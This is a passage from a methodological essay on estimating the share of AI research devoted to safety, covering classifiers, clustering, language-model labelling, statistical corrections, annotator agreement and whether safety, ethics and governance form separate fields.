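Nine papers also seems too few, because adversarial examples, the subject of Toner and Acharya's largest cluster, were already popular by then. The model probably left most work on fooling image classifiers out of the safety class, which is meant for misalignment and frontier systems. ETO's definition would include that work. If the model did leave it out, the conference count starts lower than a count using ETO's definition would, and its growth partly reflects the move from image classifiers to language models.

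### Three companies' publications, judged by title

A title alone gives a classifier much less information. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, estimated the probabilities that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1 and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

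The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke considers Anthropic's decline very robust but notes that the three companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

Rounding loses information. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety papers is four, but rounding gives zero. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this if they are accurate.

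The choice of sources matters more. A reader pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. That could explain part of the decline. Another objected that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so the denominator leaves out most of the research it should include. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers its safety share even if it does just as much safety work on language models.

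Finke describes the result as an accurate measurement of something dubiously connected to the question. That seems fair, although the accuracy is also uncertain without a check against the full papers. Finke suggests using preprints instead of blog posts and weighting each preprint by its number of authors, since a short post and a year-long project currently count the same.

### Clusters first, then papers

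Researchers can also use clusters to decide which papers are worth reading. Algorithmic Research Group, which publishes research datasets, did this for *S2ORC Safety*, a collection of 16,806 papers. The group embedded a large set of computer-science papers and clustered the embeddings. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, screened the clusters and then labelled individual papers. The group had suspicious exclusions relabelled, and finally removed 304 records with neither a title nor an abstract.

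Screening clusters first can greatly reduce the number of decisions the model makes. Suppose a corpus has a million papers in 2,000 clusters. If screening keeps 200 clusters containing 100,000 papers, the model makes 2,000 decisions about clusters and 100,000 about papers, instead of a million.

Labelling only the papers in the 200 clusters saves work but limits recall. If those clusters contain 16,000 of the 20,000 safety papers, recall can't exceed 80%, however well the model labels individual papers. The other 4,000 make up less than 0.5% of the 900,000 papers outside the clusters. Relabelling suspicious exclusions could recover some of them. The group doesn't explain what made an exclusion suspicious, but one option would be to recheck any rejected paper that is very similar to several accepted ones.

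The dataset uses a broad definition of AI safety, and the group warns users not to treat the labels as ground truth. The dataset doesn't include a figure for the share of research that is safety work. The group separately publishes a collection of 1.12 million computer-science papers. If the safety papers came from that collection, they would make up 1.5% of it. Their share of AI research would be higher, because computer science includes much more than AI.

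*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* used citations to narrow the search. It started from about 350 known safety papers and collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them. The language model Claude then classified about 3,000 of those as safety papers. The paper acknowledges that this method favours work connected to the starting papers. The search also missed articles from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research.

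### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main cost | What others can check | Sensitivity to wording | Unexpected topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Choosing and updating terms | The full list of terms | Very high | Rarely found |
| ETO's classifier | Thousands of hand labels | The label for each paper | High | Rarely found |
| Language model on each paper | One request per paper | The prompt and a reason for each label | Moderate | Found only if the prompt allows new topics |
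| Counting clusters | One request per cluster | Which papers are in each cluster | Moderate | Often found |
| Clusters, then papers | One request per cluster and per remaining paper | Both stages, if published | Moderate | Often found |

Cost used to be the main argument for counting clusters. In moiri-gamboni's project, labelling the clusters took 153 requests, while labelling every paper would have taken 112,313. But even very small projects can now afford to read every abstract. A grant from BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, paid for the conference count. Another supports *The Guardrail*, a website that uses Gemini 3 Flash to look for safety research among new arXiv papers every day. Cost still matters for larger jobs, and the maker of the Claude database switched to a cheaper model for about 70% of the papers.

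Language models also reduce the need for hand labels. Aiken and colleagues used one to identify research on chip design, and labelled far fewer papers than they would have needed to train a classifier. The prompted model had a precision of 86% but a recall of 73%, so it missed about a quarter of the relevant papers.

A language model can also label the papers used to train a cheaper classifier. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) used labels from GPT models to train a classifier to recognise AI papers. Its accuracy was 82%, nine percentage points higher than that of a classifier trained on arXiv's own categories. This approach could make it affordable to label tens of millions of papers, though the classifier may repeat the language model's mistakes.

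Counts based on language models are the easiest to inspect. A reader who disagrees with a label in the conference count can check the model's published reason and see whether the problem is the rule or the model. But the stated reason may not be how the model reached its answer. These counts are also hard to repeat exactly once a company withdraws the model. Anyone can look up the label ETO's classifier gave a paper, but it's harder to see the reason for it.

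Wording affects every method. A language model can recognise a safety paper that contains none of the expected terms and, unlike a clustering program, can follow a rule about a paper's main subject. But authors may change the model's label by adding a sentence about safety to an ordinary abstract, and a small change to the prompt may also change it. Clusters are less sensitive to a single sentence, which is a disadvantage when that sentence is the only sign of the paper's real purpose.

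### When clusters are still useful

Classifying individual papers is usually the better way to estimate safety's share of AI research, while clusters are more useful for finding out what the safety papers are about. The conference count has a fixed list of 17 subdomains, so the model has to put a paper on a new subject into whichever one fits best. Clustering the 2,328 safety papers could show that several dozen are on a topic nobody had thought to list. ETO similarly took its estimate of the share from the classifier but used the Map of Science to pick out prominent topics within safety, such as data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning.

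Clusters can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier marks 48 of the 240 papers in moiri-gamboni's electrocardiogram cluster as safety research. These papers might go unnoticed in a list of thousands, but a table of the percentage marked in each cluster would make them obvious. After reading a few, the mapper could change the prompt to exclude medical applications, which might correct all 48 at once.

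The same table can show what a classifier misses. If the classifier marks only 120 of the 205 papers in the jailbreaking cluster as safety work, the other 85 need checking. Reading those is much quicker than searching the whole corpus for missed safety papers.

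## Checking against human labels and correcting the estimate

Fixing the mistakes that stand out on a map leaves an unknown number that don't. Their effect on the measured share depends on the classifier's recall and specificity:

measured share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose recall is 0.80 and specificity is 0.98. If 2% of papers are about safety, the classifier correctly marks 1.6% of the corpus and wrongly marks another 1.96%, so the measured share is 3.56%. If the true share rises to 4%, the measured share rises to 5.12%. Safety's share of research has doubled, but it appears to have grown by only 44%.

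A specificity of 0.98 is realistic for a good classifier. Schoeberl and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI papers, and its precision and recall on 234,353 test papers imply a specificity of about 0.98. Safety is harder to define than AI, so a safety classifier may well do worse.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A researcher who knows the recall and specificity can solve the equation for the true share:

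corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a measured share of 3.56%, it gives (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 ÷ 0.78, or 2%.

Recall and specificity are estimates too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate study had estimated the test's recall at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The correction lowers the 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because it was measured on only 32 people without HIV.

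The formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, shows why:

variance = [M(1 − M) ÷ n + R(1 − R)T² ÷ m + S(1 − S)(1 − T)² ÷ r] ÷ (R + S − 1)²

M is the measured share of safety work in a corpus of n papers, and T is the corrected share. R is recall, estimated from m safety papers, and S is specificity, estimated from r non-safety papers. When T is small, T² is close to 0 and (1 − T)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about recall adds little to the uncertainty in T, while uncertainty about specificity counts almost in full.

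In a corpus of 100,000 papers with the error rates above, hand-labelling 100 safety papers and 500 non-safety papers gives the 2% estimate a standard error of 0.8 points. Labelling 2,000 non-safety papers instead of 500 halves the standard error to 0.4 points. Adding non-safety papers to the labelled sample improves the estimate more than adding safety papers.

The correction fails if the error rates come from papers unlike those in the corpus. The scores that ETO reports for its safety classifier imply a specificity of about 0.87 on the validation set. Correcting a measured share of 2% with that figure gives −17%, which is impossible. A classifier with that specificity would mark about 13% of papers as safety work even if none were. ETO's marks only 2% or 3%, so its specificity on AI research as a whole must be about 0.97 or higher.

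*Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. That makes sense when a small negative estimate is due to chance, but here it would hide that the error rates don't apply.

Error rates that change over time are harder to notice, because the results can look plausible. Suppose the true share is 2% in both 2020 and 2026, but specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97 because ordinary papers have begun to mention the risks of language models. The measured share then rises from 2.6% to 4.5%. Correcting both years with the average specificity of 0.98 makes this false increase larger, and the estimated share more than quadruples, from 0.7% in 2020 to 3.3% in 2026.

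Differences between fields cause similar errors. A classifier may wrongly label many medical papers as safety work, because their abstracts often mention patient safety, but hardly any machine translation papers. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating recall and specificity separately for each group when these rates differ between groups. Estimating the safety share this way requires a separate set of hand labels for each year or field, which soon becomes a lot of labeling.

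### Using the map to choose which papers to read

Hand labels can also measure the share directly, with the map deciding where to look for them. The researcher divides the corpus into groups, such as the safety clusters, the other clusters and the noise. People then label a random sample from each group, and the estimate is:

safety share = sum over groups of (weight × safety fraction)

A group's weight is its share of the corpus, and its safety fraction is the fraction of its sample that people labelled as safety research. Here is an invented example:

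| Group | Weight | Safety fraction | Contribution to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety clusters | 0.04 | 0.70 | 2.80% |
| Other clusters | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.46% |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.50% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 4.76% |

About 4.8% of the papers are safety work, and 41% of those are outside the safety clusters. Counting every paper in the safety clusters and none elsewhere would have given 4%. The two estimates are close only because 30% of the papers in those clusters are not safety work, which partly offsets the safety papers missed elsewhere.

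Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. Its big advantage is that errors in the map don't make the estimate systematically too high or too low. If UMAP misplaces papers or a language model mislabels a cluster, the groups will be less distinct and the estimate less precise. The choice of threshold for a safety cluster also matters much less, since people sample papers on both sides of it.

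With 200 labels per group, the standard error is:

√[sum of weight² × fraction × (1 − fraction) ÷ 200] = 0.7 points

The noise accounts for three-quarters of the variance and the safety clusters for only 3%. Another 600 labels in the noise would reduce the standard error to 0.46 points, while the same 600 in the safety clusters would leave it at 0.69.

For a fixed number of labels, the best allocation to each group is proportional to weight × √[fraction × (1 − fraction)]. In the example, roughly 75 of the 600 labels should go to the safety clusters, 185 to the other clusters and 340 to the noise, for a standard error of 0.61 points. A simple random sample of 600 papers from the whole corpus would have a standard error of 0.87 points. Nobody knows the fractions in advance, so it's sensible to label about 50 papers per group first and use the results to allocate the rest.

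The 1% estimate for the other clusters would be based on only two papers out of 200. Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.6% for that fraction, and these clusters make up nearly half of the corpus. If people found no safety papers among those 200, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. The Wilson interval would still extend to 1.9%.

Annotators' mistakes affect the estimate in the same way as a classifier's. If an annotator wrongly marks one in 50 irrelevant papers as safety research, the errors in the noise and the other clusters alone add about 1.9 points to the estimated share. A second person should therefore check every paper in those two groups that the annotator marked as safety research, which would be only about 16 papers here.

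### Agreement between annotators

A corrected share can only be as reliable as the human labels, and a common way to test those is to have two people label the same papers independently. The percentage of papers on which they agree is misleading for a rare class. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two people label the same 100 papers. Each marks 10 as safety research, and they have six of those 10 in common. They also agree on the 86 papers that neither marked, so the observed agreement is 92%. If they had marked papers at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If they had marked completely different papers, they would still have agreed on 80% of the papers, but kappa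 would be −0.11.

Kappa can also be low when annotators rarely disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12 because they judged nearly all the points correct. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure, was 0.81.

AC1 is a poor choice for safety research, though, because it would be 0.76 even in the example where the two people marked completely different papers. The clearest solution is to publish the counts, such as six papers marked by both people, four only by the first, four only by the second, and 86 by neither.

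ETO reported 75% agreement between annotators but no kappa. If each annotator marked 31% of the articles as safety work, about the same share as in ETO's validation set, kappa would be 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. ETO says its definition leaves "room for reasonable disagreement", which is consistent with the annotators disagreeing on 25% of the articles.

People agree much more easily on whether a paper uses AI than on whether safety is its main subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), experts labelled natural science papers for AI use with an average kappa of 0.964, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. AI use is usually clear when an abstract mentions a neural network, while identifying a paper's main subject takes judgement.

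Labels can also disagree because they rest on different definitions of safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to find safety papers at 12 conferences, with a definition that included robustness and explainability. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, used a narrower definition centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and Silva's model classed only 27.3% of them as safety. Statistical correction cannot resolve a difference in definition, so human labels are useful for checking a classifier only if the labellers followed the same written definition as the classifier.

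### Language models as annotators

Silva's study measured safety's share of AI research using language models and a little human checking. One DeepSeek model screened 69,290 papers from ten conferences for safety and ethics research. Another then classified whether safety or ethics was a main goal of each paper. By this count, safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

To test the labels, Silva ran Gemma 4, a model from a different family, on samples of the papers, weighting each group by its size in the corpus. The models agreed on 98% of papers in the screening step, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on 85% when judging whether the concern was a main goal, with a kappa of 0.46. That judgement reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

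One of the study's authors then labelled the 131 cases where the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96 of them. But nobody checked the papers the models agreed on, and two models can easily make the same mistake. If both had wrongly rejected 1% of the roughly 61,000 papers that the screening removed, the study would have missed about 600 safety papers, and this check couldn't have found any of them. Silva points out that the human check doesn't measure accuracy over the whole corpus and that the study's confidence intervals leave out classification error.

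*Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) compared seven language models on classifying laboratory tests. On the largest dataset, every pair of models agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.9. This agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but models trained on similar text may share the same misunderstandings.

Labels look less accurate when people check them. In *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025), three researchers rated the topics that GPT-4o had given to 100 papers. They gave a label 2 points if it was the best available and 1 if it was relevant but another was better. The average was 1.53 and no label was irrelevant, so GPT-4o chose the best topic only a little over half the time. Choosing a relevant topic instead of the best one could also distort a safety count that allows each paper only one class.

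Rare and debatable categories are harder still. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) used a language model to pick out 100 pairs of papers with an apparent dispute over whether one had anticipated the other, and human annotators confirmed 59 of them. The two people who labelled all 100 pairs had a kappa of 0.62 on this question, so people found some of the cases difficult too.

Prompted models can do much better on some subjects, as Aiken and colleagues found with papers on developing language models. They used a small set of hand-labelled papers to write the prompt and a larger random sample to evaluate it. This procedure is worth copying, because testing a prompt on the papers used to write it would make it look too accurate.

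### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines machine labels for a whole corpus with human labels for a small random sample. It adjusts the share of papers the machine labeled as safety work by the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested this method on several real datasets. In every case, the confidence interval calculated from machine labels alone, without accounting for their errors, missed the true value.

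Suppose a language model marks 5.0% of 100,000 papers as safety research, and people label 1,000 of them chosen at random:

| | People: safety | People: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model: safety | 24 | 28 |
| Model: not safety | 6 | 942 |

In the sample, people marked 3.0% of papers as safety work and the model marked 5.2%, so the model's share was 2.2 percentage points too high. The model marked 5.0% of the whole corpus, so the corrected estimate is 5.0% − 2.2% = 2.8%. Because the sample comes from the papers being counted, the researcher doesn't have to borrow error rates from another corpus, as often happens with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

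However, the standard error of this estimate is 0.58 points, while the human labels alone would give 3.0% with a standard error of 0.54. The model wrongly marks so many papers that using its labels in full does more harm than good. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ (lambda), in a formula that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also uses:

share = λ × machine share of unlabelled papers + human share of sample − λ × machine share of sample

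The formula uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and makes full use of the machine labels when λ is 1. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. The best λ here is about 0.46, which gives a share of 2.9% with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 1,540 labeled papers instead of 1,000.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs and warns that researchers who treat machine labels as correct will collect too few. At two minutes per abstract, labelling 1,000 papers takes about 33 hours. Even a small project could manage that.

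Some projects need the same human labels both to train the classifier and to correct its estimate. A classifier usually makes fewer errors on papers it was trained on, so measuring its errors on those papers would make the correction too small. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) address this by training several copies of the classifier, each without part of the labelled papers, and measuring each copy's errors on the part left out. They found this more efficient than setting aside some labels just for training.

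The sample can also favor papers whose labels would be most useful, such as those the model is unsure about. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to do this and still get valid confidence intervals. The researcher has to record each paper's chance of selection and give more weight to papers that were unlikely to be chosen. A simpler option for a map is to use prediction-powered inference separately in the safety clusters, the other clusters and the noise, then combine the results, weighting each group by its share of the papers.

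### What to report

Someone publishing a safety share should include:

- the corpus, the dates it covers and how many duplicates were removed
- the definition of safety research, with decisions on borderline cases
- the exact prompt and model version, or the clustering settings and random seeds
- the number of papers in the safety clusters, the other clusters and the noise, and any threshold, fixed before counting
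- how many papers people labelled in each group, how they chose them and whether they could see the machine's labels
- the counts behind the agreement between two annotators, as well as kappa
- a table of human labels against machine labels, for each year if the study measures growth
- the share before and after correction, with a confidence interval that includes classification error
- the label for every paper, so that others can recalculate the share with their own definition

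## Counting alignment and governance separately

If every paper has a label, readers can recalculate the safety share with their own definition. The result can depend heavily on how they classify governance and ethics. Several studies have mapped these areas, but their maps differ on whether governance is a separate topic, mostly because the researchers collected different papers.

### Whether governance forms a cluster

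Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, mapped 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers. They embedded the titles and abstracts with SPECTER, drew the map with UMAP and used k-means to divide the articles into five clusters. They then skimmed the articles, looked at who had written the most in each cluster, and suggested these names:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement
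- alignment foundations, on basic concepts and formal theory
- tool alignment, on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models
- AI governance, on how society can best manage the transition to advanced AI
- value alignment, on learning what people want and keeping systems from acting against it

The governance cluster had 383 articles. That is 13.5% of the 2,845 articles in the corpus, or 12.0% of the 3,201 total from adding up the five cluster sizes.

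A separate governance cluster is weaker evidence than it looks, because k-means always produces as many clusters as the user requests. Kirchner and colleagues chose five clusters using the elbow method, which means stopping when adding another cluster no longer improves the fit by much. They also warn that formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers may have affected the embeddings.

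The map is now mostly of historical interest. Three-quarters of it is forum posts, and it treats language models as typical tools rather than agents. Developers now run language models as agents, so the boundary between those two clusters is less clear. Interpretability had no cluster of its own in 2022 but is the largest safety subdomain in the 2026 conference count. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in that count are about agent foundations, but the count leaves out forums, where much of that work appears.

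*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found no governance cluster. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of these, rejecting papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't express a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow domain.

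A map of the terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts had four clusters: safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and a broad group concerned with people and society. Governance papers would mostly fall in the broad group, along with papers on trust, health and safety assurance.

The most common risk in the review was noise and outliers in data, which a reader would not expect from any of the five names from 2022. The search terms probably explain much of the difference. Papers on noisy data often contain the word "robust", while a paper on AI regulation may contain none of the three safety terms.

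Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology and is not only about existential risk. Their review found plenty of such work, but it can't show how common research on existential risk is, because they left out forums and most preprints, where much of that research appears. Their search also ended in November 2023.

### What safety and ethics papers have in common

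*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. The safety papers are the 383 from the earlier review and 1,397 from a list of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The two sets are nearly equal in size because of how the researchers collected them, so the map can't be used to compare the sizes of the two fields.

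The researchers used term maps and BERTopic to draft categories of risks and of ways to reduce them. One researcher then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories in each of two rounds, first from its own field's list and then from both lists. The second round shows the overlap between the fields, because an ethics paper could receive a safety category and a safety paper could receive an ethics category.

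AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, changes in data after training, malicious use and weak governance, though often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that help people hold a system's owners to account after it fails, while safety researchers want ones that help prevent the failure. Other subjects are largely confined to one field. Ethics papers cover the monitoring of workers by algorithms, environmental inequality and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, while safety papers cover tampering with a system's rewards, unsafe exploration and collusion between AI agents. Ethics researchers commonly use participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects in its design, but safety researchers almost never do.

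Ethics and safety researchers both worry about poor international coordination and a lack of standards. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way of assigning liability, while safety papers are more concerned with keeping systems technically reliable throughout their use. Only the ethics list of solutions has a category for "governance, accountability and compliance", though the nearest safety category, safe deployment engineering, includes some governance frameworks. Counting only the safety papers would therefore miss much of the governance research.

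On average, the embeddings of safety and ethics papers have grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. A change in the mix of safety papers could also contribute, since the 383 reviewed papers stop in 2023 and the other sources include several governance institutes.

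The main limitation is that a paper's source determined its field. A FAccT paper on jailbreaking counts as ethics, and a paper on fairness from a safety organisation could count as safety. The map therefore shows how papers from two sets of sources differ, but not whether safety and ethics would separate if nobody had divided them beforehand.

Someone mapping the research could test this by clustering all 3,550 papers without using their labels and comparing the clusters with the safety–ethics split. The two might well match only loosely. *Whose fairness?* (2026) used UMAP and HDBSCAN to cluster 692 abstracts on AI bias, then compared the clusters with the domains its researchers had assigned. With UMAP's default settings, the adjusted Rand index was only 0.36.

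### How often the two communities work together

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed if it had keywords from both.

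They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. If authors from two equally large groups paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%. They also found that safety researchers collaborated within their own field 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers 68.2% of the time.

These figures imply that the calculation used only two groups. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which puts 491 of 591 collaborations (83.1%) within a single field. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) had keywords from both lists. The calculation must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one field. If it left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors. The 51% probably overstates how many people work in both fields, though, because a safety researcher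 who once used the word "transparency" would count as mixed.

Other evidence for the divide is less convincing. The most connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from having a few very well-connected authors, which is common in research networks.

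Another measure was the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. This was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. Two ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected, at 15.0%, so part of the apparent gap between the fields comes from a lack of connections within ethics.

For their check on the language model's filtering, Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two people who judged 120 papers. The figure appears to be simple agreement, without the correction for chance, because the two people agreed on 111 papers and 111 ÷ 120 is 0.925. The check also covered only whether a paper belonged in the corpus, so it didn't test the split between safety and ethics, which came from the keywords.

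### One field or two

These results support two readings. On one, safety and ethics are separate fields with their own conferences, methods and collaborators. On the other, they are a single field with two vocabularies, in which people write about "interpretability" or "transparency" depending on whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller's corpus shows how much the choice matters:

| What counts as safety research | Papers | Share of the corpus |
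|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Pure safety and mixed | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Safety, ethics and mixed | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Treating alignment and governance as one field more than doubles the share, even though every paper keeps the same label. The combined share also depends on which conferences are included. Three of the 12 specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning, and they supply 1.6% of all the papers but 23% of the relevant ones. Without them, the combined share is 4.9%.

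The evidence on collaboration supports the existence of separate communities more strongly than separate subjects, since people can study the same problem without writing a paper together. The subject matters more when measuring a share of research. The overlaps in interpretability, misuse and governance are too large to ignore, but most work on reward tampering or discriminatory hiring clearly belongs to one side. It therefore makes sense to publish the safety, ethics and mixed counts separately. A funder interested in loss of control over AI systems will want a different total from one interested in all harmful effects of AI.

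### Where governance papers go missing

Governance research is easier to miss than alignment or ethics research because it often appears in law reviews, policy journals and reports, which most of the maps above leave out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their ethics corpus lacks legal and governance venues, and Roytburg and Miller exclude journals and industry reports. A corpus drawn only from machine-learning conferences will probably contain little governance research, since the conference count included only 26 governance papers.

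Definitions also exclude some of the remaining work. ETO leaves out most public policy research, and Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on their ethics list. In their scheme, a paper on regulating catastrophic risks would never count as pure safety. It would be mixed if it mentioned existential risk, but pure ethics if "AI regulation" were its only keyword.

Even the word "governance" can mislead. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They first searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about safety or reliability.

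| Institutions | Safety and reliability papers | All generative AI papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 795 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Companies | 383 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Total | 1,178 | 9,439 | 12.5% |

The middle column adds two rows of the original table, because the "All Generative AI" row contains only the papers that are not about safety. Dividing the safety row by that row alone would give shares that are too high, 13.0% for universities and 17.8% for companies. Strauss and colleagues also weighted each paper by the fraction of its authors at the institutions they studied. With this weighting, the shares are 12.2% for universities and 16.7% for companies.

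Strauss and colleagues use "AI governance research" to mean all research on safety and reliability, including alignment, privacy and performance tests, so their 12.5% figure is not the share of AI research on governance alone. Policy and governance is only one of their eight categories, and they found that it was consistently a low priority for the companies.

A separate keyword search gives a rough idea of how small the governance part may be. Strauss and colleagues looked for work on audits, model cards (documents describing a model's uses and limits) and standards for testing or evaluation. After weighting by authorship, they found 15 such papers from the universities and 7 from the companies, together about 0.4% of the 5,105 weighted papers. Research on treaties or legislation would add to this, but the corpus includes only papers whose title or abstract contains a generative AI term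 such as "language model", and "artificial intelligence" alone does not qualify.

The governance count is also less reliable when a classifier has to choose one category for each paper, as it did for Strauss and colleagues. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 papers has 200 on alignment and 60 on governance. Of the governance papers, 20 are also about alignment and another 30 are also about ethics. If the classifier puts all the overlapping papers under governance, governance's share is 0.6%. If it puts them all under the other subject, the share is 0.1%. The 20 papers shared with alignment can change the alignment count by only 10%, from 200 to 180. Allowing several categories per paper, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did, avoids this problem, provided that the total counts each paper only once.

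### Boundaries inherited from seed papers

Many of these corpora began with a seed, which is a list of papers, organisations or surveys that the researchers already associated with safety. A narrow seed can exclude relevant research before anyone clusters or counts it, because researchers tend to cite people in their own community.

Suppose 10,000 AI papers include 1,000 on safety, of which 600 come from one community and 400 from another. A mapper starts with well-known papers from the first community and collects every safety paper that cites at least three of them. If 80% of the first community's papers meet this test but only 10% of the second's do, the mapper finds 480 papers from the first and 40 from the second. The measured safety share is then 5.2% instead of 10%, and the second community appears to produce about 8% of safety research instead of 40%.

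Kirchner and colleagues started with the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* from early 2020 and added papers from other bibliographies or by their own judgement. Their first results showed the number of alignment papers on arXiv falling in recent years, so they suspected that their collection was missing new work.

To find alignment research, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers cited in them. This is harder than separating alignment papers from unrelated work, because papers often cite others on the same subject. They report that the classifier performed well and also worked on papers from unrelated sources.

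Kirchner and colleagues then ran the classifier on arXiv's cs.AI category and added the papers that scored above their cut-off, which turned the decline into rapid growth. Adding these papers corrected for the age of the seed list, but the classifier was trained on that list, so it would tend to miss work that the original compilers wouldn't have recognised as alignment research. The search also covered only cs.AI, so it couldn't find governance papers filed only under Computers and Society.

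The 2026 map of safety and ethics reuses all 383 papers from the 2025 review, so it also inherits the way that review selected them. At most 117 of those papers came from following citations, so the review's search terms probably shaped the set more than its 11 seed papers did. For the other 1,397 safety papers, the map started from a list of organisations. The list includes Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all closely associated with AI safety, as well as governance groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. It would probably miss a law professor working alone on liability for AI accidents. The choice of sources may therefore explain some of the differences between the safety and ethics halves of the map, including the near absence of participatory methods from safety.

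Keyword lists can be limited by their sources in the same way. Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from surveys of safety and of ethics, then tested them on papers cited in the same surveys. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They would probably find a smaller share of the research that the surveys overlooked.

A mapper can check for this by building the corpus several times from different seeds, for example one from alignment researchers, one from ethics conferences and one from law and policy journals. Each search should use the same definition of safety, and should draw on the same set of AI papers so that the denominator stays the same. If the three searches find mostly the same papers, the choice of seeds matters little. If each finds hundreds of papers that the others miss, the mapper should combine the results and remove duplicates before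 counting.

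## Measuring change over time

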